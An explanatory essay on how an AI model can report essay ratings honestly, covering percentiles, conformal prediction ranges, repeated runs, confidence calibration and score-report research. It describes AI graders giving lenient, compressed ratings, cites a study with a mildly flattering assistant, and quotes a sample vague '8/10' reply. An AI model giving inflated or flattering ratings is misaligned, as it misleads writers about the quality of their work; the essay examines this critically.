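A rating can be an essay's place in a named group, a sign that the essay meets a described standard, or a prediction of the mark a named judge would give it.

| Meaning | What to tell the user | Data it needs | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in a group | "Of 200 essays from this course, 45% got a lower rating and 10% a higher one." | The assistant's ratings of those essays, with the same prompt | A recount, or new essays from the course that get a different mix of ratings |
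| Standard met | "This essay explains how its evidence supports every main claim, which earns a 4 out of 5." | A rubric, and marked essays to check that people read it the same way | A main claim whose evidence the essay doesn't explain |
| Forecast | "Teachers on this course would probably give this about 70, and nine times in ten between 59 and 81." | Essays that those teachers have marked | New marks that fall outside such ranges much more than one time in ten |

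Only a batch of essays can refute the forecast, since a single mark of 85 could be one of the expected misses. If the teachers mark 50 new essays and only 35 of the marks fall within the forecast ranges, the ranges are too narrow.

A standard can be tested only if its description is specific enough to check. *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (Yang, Uhde and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for cover letters compiled from careers advice. A letter gets the top score for qualifications if it names one or two of the applicant's strongest qualifications and relates them to the job, which any reader can check. The top score for basic information requires an "engaging and gripping" opening, which two readers could judge differently.

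### A percentile from 200 essays

Suppose an assistant has rated 200 marked essays out of 10, and used only four scores.

| Rating | Essays | Share rated lower | Share rated higher | Place in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 0% | 90% | Up to the 10th percentile |
| 7 | 70 | 10% | 55% | 10th to 45th |
| 8 | 90 | 45% | 10% | 45th to 90th |
| 9 | 20 | 90% | 0% | 90th or above |

An essay with an 8 is rated higher than 45 percent of the group and lower than 10 percent, and it ties with the rest. Its percentile could be anywhere from the 45th, if a program counts only the lower ratings, to the 90th, if it also counts the ties. OnlineStatBook, a statistics textbook, notes that percentile has no universally accepted definition. Telling the user what share of the group rated lower and what share rated higher avoids having to choose one.

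The width of that range shows the user how little information an 8 gives. If the assistant had used ten scores equally often, an 8 would cover 10 percentile points instead of 45. If it had given every essay an 8, the user would read that 0 percent did worse and 0 percent did better. These percentages don't reveal leniency, because subtracting two points from every rating would leave them unchanged. They also don't reveal compression that causes no ties, as when an assistant rates everything between 70 and 76 but uses decimals, though in that case converting the ratings to percentiles has already corrected the compression.

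These places describe the assistant's ordering of the essays, which may differ from the teachers'. If its judgments correlate at 0.5 with human marks and both have bell-shaped distributions, about 39 percent of the essays with an 8 fall in the bottom half of the group by human marks. The teacher can check this by looking up the marks of those 90 essays. If the essays are a sample from a larger group, the shares also have a margin of error. The 45 percent is accurate to about ±7 points with 200 essays and about ±22 with 20.

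Readers misjudge percentiles even when the figures are right. In *The perfidy of percentiles*, Bowman (2002) asked third-year psychology students to compare percentile ranks with IQ scores, and their errors were consistent with believing that percentiles are evenly spaced. Percentiles are much closer together in the middle of the distribution. If marks have a standard deviation of 8, moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes 2 marks, but moving from the 85th to the 95th takes 5. *How are subscores reported* uses plainer wording, in which 89 percent of the students in the school district "scored lower". This tells readers which group is being compared and doesn't require them to understand percentiles.

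### Why repeated runs mislead

If a user asks for the same rating five times and gets 8, 8, 7, 8 and 8, the close scores show only that the assistant is consistent. On the Portuguese essays in Sunkavalli's study, a model's repeated scores for one essay typically varied by about 43 points out of 1,000. The typical error against the human marks was much larger, at 165 points for the closest models and 243 for the furthest, even after averaging three runs. Anyone who took 43 points as the margin of error would think the scores were four to six times as precise as they were.

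Setting the temperature to 0 cut the variation between runs by 38 to 100 percent, depending on the model. The models' average scores moved by at most 9 points, so the harsh models still scored work more harshly than the others.

*How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) compares measures of uncertainty that all come from repeated runs on the same essay. One counts the different grades, and another takes the share of runs that miss the most common grade. If ten runs give six 7s, three 8s and one 9, the measures are 3 and 40 percent. If all ten runs give an 8, they are 1 and 0 percent, even if every teacher would give the essay a 5. Small variation therefore doesn't show that a grade is accurate, though large variation is still a useful warning that a person should look at the essay.

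The assistant's confidence in its rating has a similar weakness. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), Claude Haiku's average stated confidence fell from .91 on work that human markers agreed about to .83 on work that divided them, but Gemini Lite's fell only from .99 to .98. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found that confidence bunches near the top of its scale whether it comes from the model's own statement, its repeated answers or its probabilities. Confidence can therefore be as lenient and compressed as the ratings, and should also be checked against human marks. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) matched confidence to actual accuracy more closely by also using an estimate of how ambiguous the students' answers were.

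### Ranges that include the error against human marks

Giving the user an honest range requires a sample of work that has already been marked. The usual method is conformal prediction, which *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied to language models' ratings. The simplest version of the method has three steps.

1. Have the assistant rate n essays that people have marked, and write down the size of each error. If the ratings go through a conversion, fit it on other essays.
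2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a 90 percent range, take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
3. Subtract that error from each new rating and add it to find the two ends of the range.

If 99 essays have both an AI rating and a human mark, and the 90th smallest gap between the two is 12 points, a new essay rated 70 gets a range of 58 to 82. On average, at least 90 percent of such ranges will contain the human mark, however the gaps are distributed, as long as the new essays come from the same mix as the marked ones.

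In the running example, where ratings and marks correlate at 0.5, an essay with a converted rating of 70 gets a range of about 59 to 81. Without seeing the essay, someone who knew only the average and spread of the marks could give a range of 53 to 79. Having the assistant read the essay therefore narrows the range only from 26 points to about 23.

Sheng and colleagues found that the width of the range depends heavily on the task. The table shows the narrowest ranges that reached 90 percent coverage when GPT-4o mini rated work from 1 to 5.

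| Work | Average width of range | Human marks within range |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries, consistency | 0.69 | 91% |
| News summaries, coherence | 2.87 | 93% |
| One set of reasoning answers | 3.82 | 97% |

A range of 3.82 points covers nearly the whole scale, so a user could learn almost nothing from the rating. The width may be partly due to the small sample, since there were only about 200 reasoning answers for both fitting and testing. A range can also be narrow because nearly all the human marks are alike, so a narrow range doesn't always show that the assistant rates well.

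In *Beyond the Score*, Karim, Wang and Yuan (2025) trained three small models on 1,248 marked essays, then used them to give school essays sets of possible scores instead of single scores. On a scale from 2 to 12, the sets contained 2.7 to 3.5 scores on average and included the human score 91 percent of the time, while the single most likely score was right only about half the time. An answer like "probably a 7, 8 or 9" is therefore less satisfying than "8" but much more often correct. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) extends the method to several models rating together.

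The 90 percent figure is an average over all essays, and the rate can be much lower for strong ones. In the running example, the ranges would contain the mark for only about 43 percent of essays that deserve an 82, because the conversion pulls their ratings towards the average. So an assistant should not promise that the range is equally reliable for every user.

### What readers of score reports understand

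Exam boards have more experience than AI developers in explaining measurement error to the public. *Evaluating Parent Comprehension of Measurement Error Information Presented in Score Reports* (Kannan, Zapata-Rivera and Bryant, 2021) cites a 2019 review in which 27 of 47 American states gave a margin of error in their reports on students.

Kannan and colleagues showed 196 parents a mathematics report for an imaginary child. Each parent saw one of three versions, chosen at random: no margin of error, an error bar with a brief note, or an error bar with a detailed note. Parents who saw a margin of error better understood that the score could vary, and parents in all three groups said they would want one in their own child's report. The study did not test what parents do with a real child's result.

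Earlier research was less encouraging. Some readers take scores to be exact, while others think an error bar means somebody marked the test wrongly. In a focus group of 11 parents, one asked where "the good test" was, so that the child could take that one. The researchers advised against showing error bars to parents, but a group of 11 is weak evidence compared with a randomised experiment.

An assistant can describe the error that matters to a student by saying "Teachers gave essays with this rating anything from 59 to 81". A margin is usually explained in terms of repeat attempts. ETS's *Scale Scores and Error Band*, guidance from an American testing company, describes the band as the scores a student would likely get by taking the assessment several times. The equivalent for an assistant, "if you asked again, you'd probably get a 7 or an 8", would be true but misleading, because every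 repeat would be equally lenient.

A margin doesn't help if the unit means nothing to the reader. *Useful and Almost Number-free Reports* (2014) gives the example of a would-be dog walker who gets a postcard with a score of "509 GRits ± 41". Zenisky and colleagues recommend involving the intended readers while designing a report. A developer could show a dozen users the sentence that explains the rating, ask them to put it in their own words, and then ask whether the rating predicts their teacher's mark. If the sentence is meant to describe a standard and half of them say yes, it needs rewriting.

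### What an inflated rating does to the writer

A generous rating might lead a writer to stop revising too soon. Yang and colleagues came closest to testing this. They had 137 people write a cover letter for a job in social media marketing. A few days later, each person got harsh written criticism and a random score of 4 or 2 out of 5 "among all candidates". People with the low score changed more of their wording when they revised. On a scale where 1 means the same words in the same proportions, the similarity between their two drafts averaged .81, compared with .87 for people with the high score. But two raters who didn't know the purpose of the study found no reliable difference in the quality of the new letters. The writers' confidence in their writing fell in both groups, with no reliable difference between them.

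The experiment can't show whether a high rating makes people stop revising, because everyone had to lengthen the letter from 250 words to at least 280. Outside the experiment, an 8 from an assistant also tends to come with praise rather than harsh criticism.

Naveed and Fain saw a similar pattern in their email task, which involved no ratings. People whose assistant put accuracy first added about 15 words to their drafts, and people with a mildly flattering assistant added about 7, but the final emails were equally good. In both studies, people revised more after a less favourable response without producing better work. The tasks were short and the participants were paid to take part, so a student with a dissertation at stake might make better use of the criticism.

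The content of the comments seems to matter more. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 354 students on an undergraduate course. Some students got comments that teaching assistants wrote alone, and others got comments from teaching assistants who could adopt and edit an AI's suggestions. The second group's revisions were better by half a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 70th.

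*Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) followed high school students in Los Angeles and Maryland. Students whose teachers' grades were inflated on average later had lower test scores, were less likely to finish school or enrol in college, and earned less. When teachers were lenient only about passing, students repeated a year less often and graduated more often, with little long-run change. An inflated 8 that an assistant gives a user in private probably does much less harm, because a teacher's grades arrive over months and go on a transcript. But the study suggests that leniency at one boundary, such as the pass mark, can have different consequences from leniency across the whole scale.

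None of these experiments measured whether people submit their work. But if all 110 writers whose essays got an 8 or a 9, out of the 200, entered a competition that shortlists 20, at least 90 of them would not be shortlisted. A writer who knew that 89 other essays also got an 8 might revise before entering.

### An ordinary chat with no marked sample

Many students already ask language models for feedback on essays, including in high-stakes situations, according to ai@cam's summary of the OPRAISE project. Most requests for a rating come without any marked essays. The assistant then has no record of 200 ratings, so any percentile or 90 percent range it gave would be made up. It can still tell the user something they can check.

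Naming the comparison group is the easiest improvement. A 15-year-old who reads "a 6 for a first-year university essay" will see at once that the assistant used the wrong standard, although naming the group doesn't guarantee that the score is right. Describing the scores on either side is more useful. If the assistant says that a 5 would lack evidence and a 7 would explain how the evidence supports each claim, the user can reread the essay and decide whether they disagree with the 6.

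The assistant can also say what would raise the rating, so the user can make the change and ask again in a new chat, though a rise of one point proves little. *The Brand War* (2026), a study of 19 students who revised their writing with an AI's feedback, found that some scores dropped slightly between drafts, probably because the AI scored nearly equivalent drafts differently. The class average rose from about 66 on the first attempt to about 80 on the last, but only three students were still revising by then. The average student gained 3.7 points. Since the scores came from the AI, even a real rise may partly reflect the AI's preferences, and a teacher's opinion of the two drafts would be better evidence.

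### Whether to give a number at all

The assistant could instead decline to give a number and offer only written criticism. Without a marked sample, the number adds little to the comments, yet the user may act on it rather than on them. Zenisky and colleagues observe that scores and their presentation are what most people remember about tests. A student may remember getting an 8 but forget the comment that the third paragraph had no evidence.

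Leaving out the number doesn't remove leniency, because words like "strong" and "solid" are ratings too. Nobody can calculate the offset in those words, whereas a teacher can measure and correct the error in a number. Some users also have a good reason to want a number, such as choosing which of four drafts to work on. If an assistant refuses to give one, the user can easily get a lenient rating from another assistant.

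Declining to give a number makes most sense when the user would treat it as a forecast, for example to decide whether to pay a competition's entry fee, and the assistant has no marks to base a forecast on. If the user supplies a rubric, the number is worth giving because the user can check it against the rubric's description of that score. For a casual request, giving a number seems better than refusing, provided that the assistant names the standard it used, gives its reasons, and says it isn't predicting a grade.

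### "Rate my essay out of 10", before and after

Suppose a student in the last year of school asks for a rating of an essay on banning cars from city centres. A typical unhelpful reply would be:

> 8/10. This is a strong, well-written essay with a clear argument. With a little polishing it could be excellent.

The student can't tell what the 8 compares the essay with, or what to polish. A better reply would be:

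> I'd give this a 6 out of 10 as a final-year school essay. I haven't compared my ratings with any teacher's marks, so this isn't a prediction of your grade. It's better than a 5 because every paragraph makes one clear claim and supports it with a fact. It isn't a 7 yet because you don't explain how the visitor numbers in paragraph 3 show that shops would benefit, and you raise the problem of disabled drivers in paragraph 4 without answering it. I'd fix those two things before changing the style. If you paste in your teacher's mark scheme, I'll assess the essay against that instead.

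If the school had tested the assistant on essays its teachers had marked out of 100, the assistant could replace the warning about grades with a forecast, such as "Your teachers would probably give this about 58, and there is a 90% chance that their mark would be between 47 and 69."
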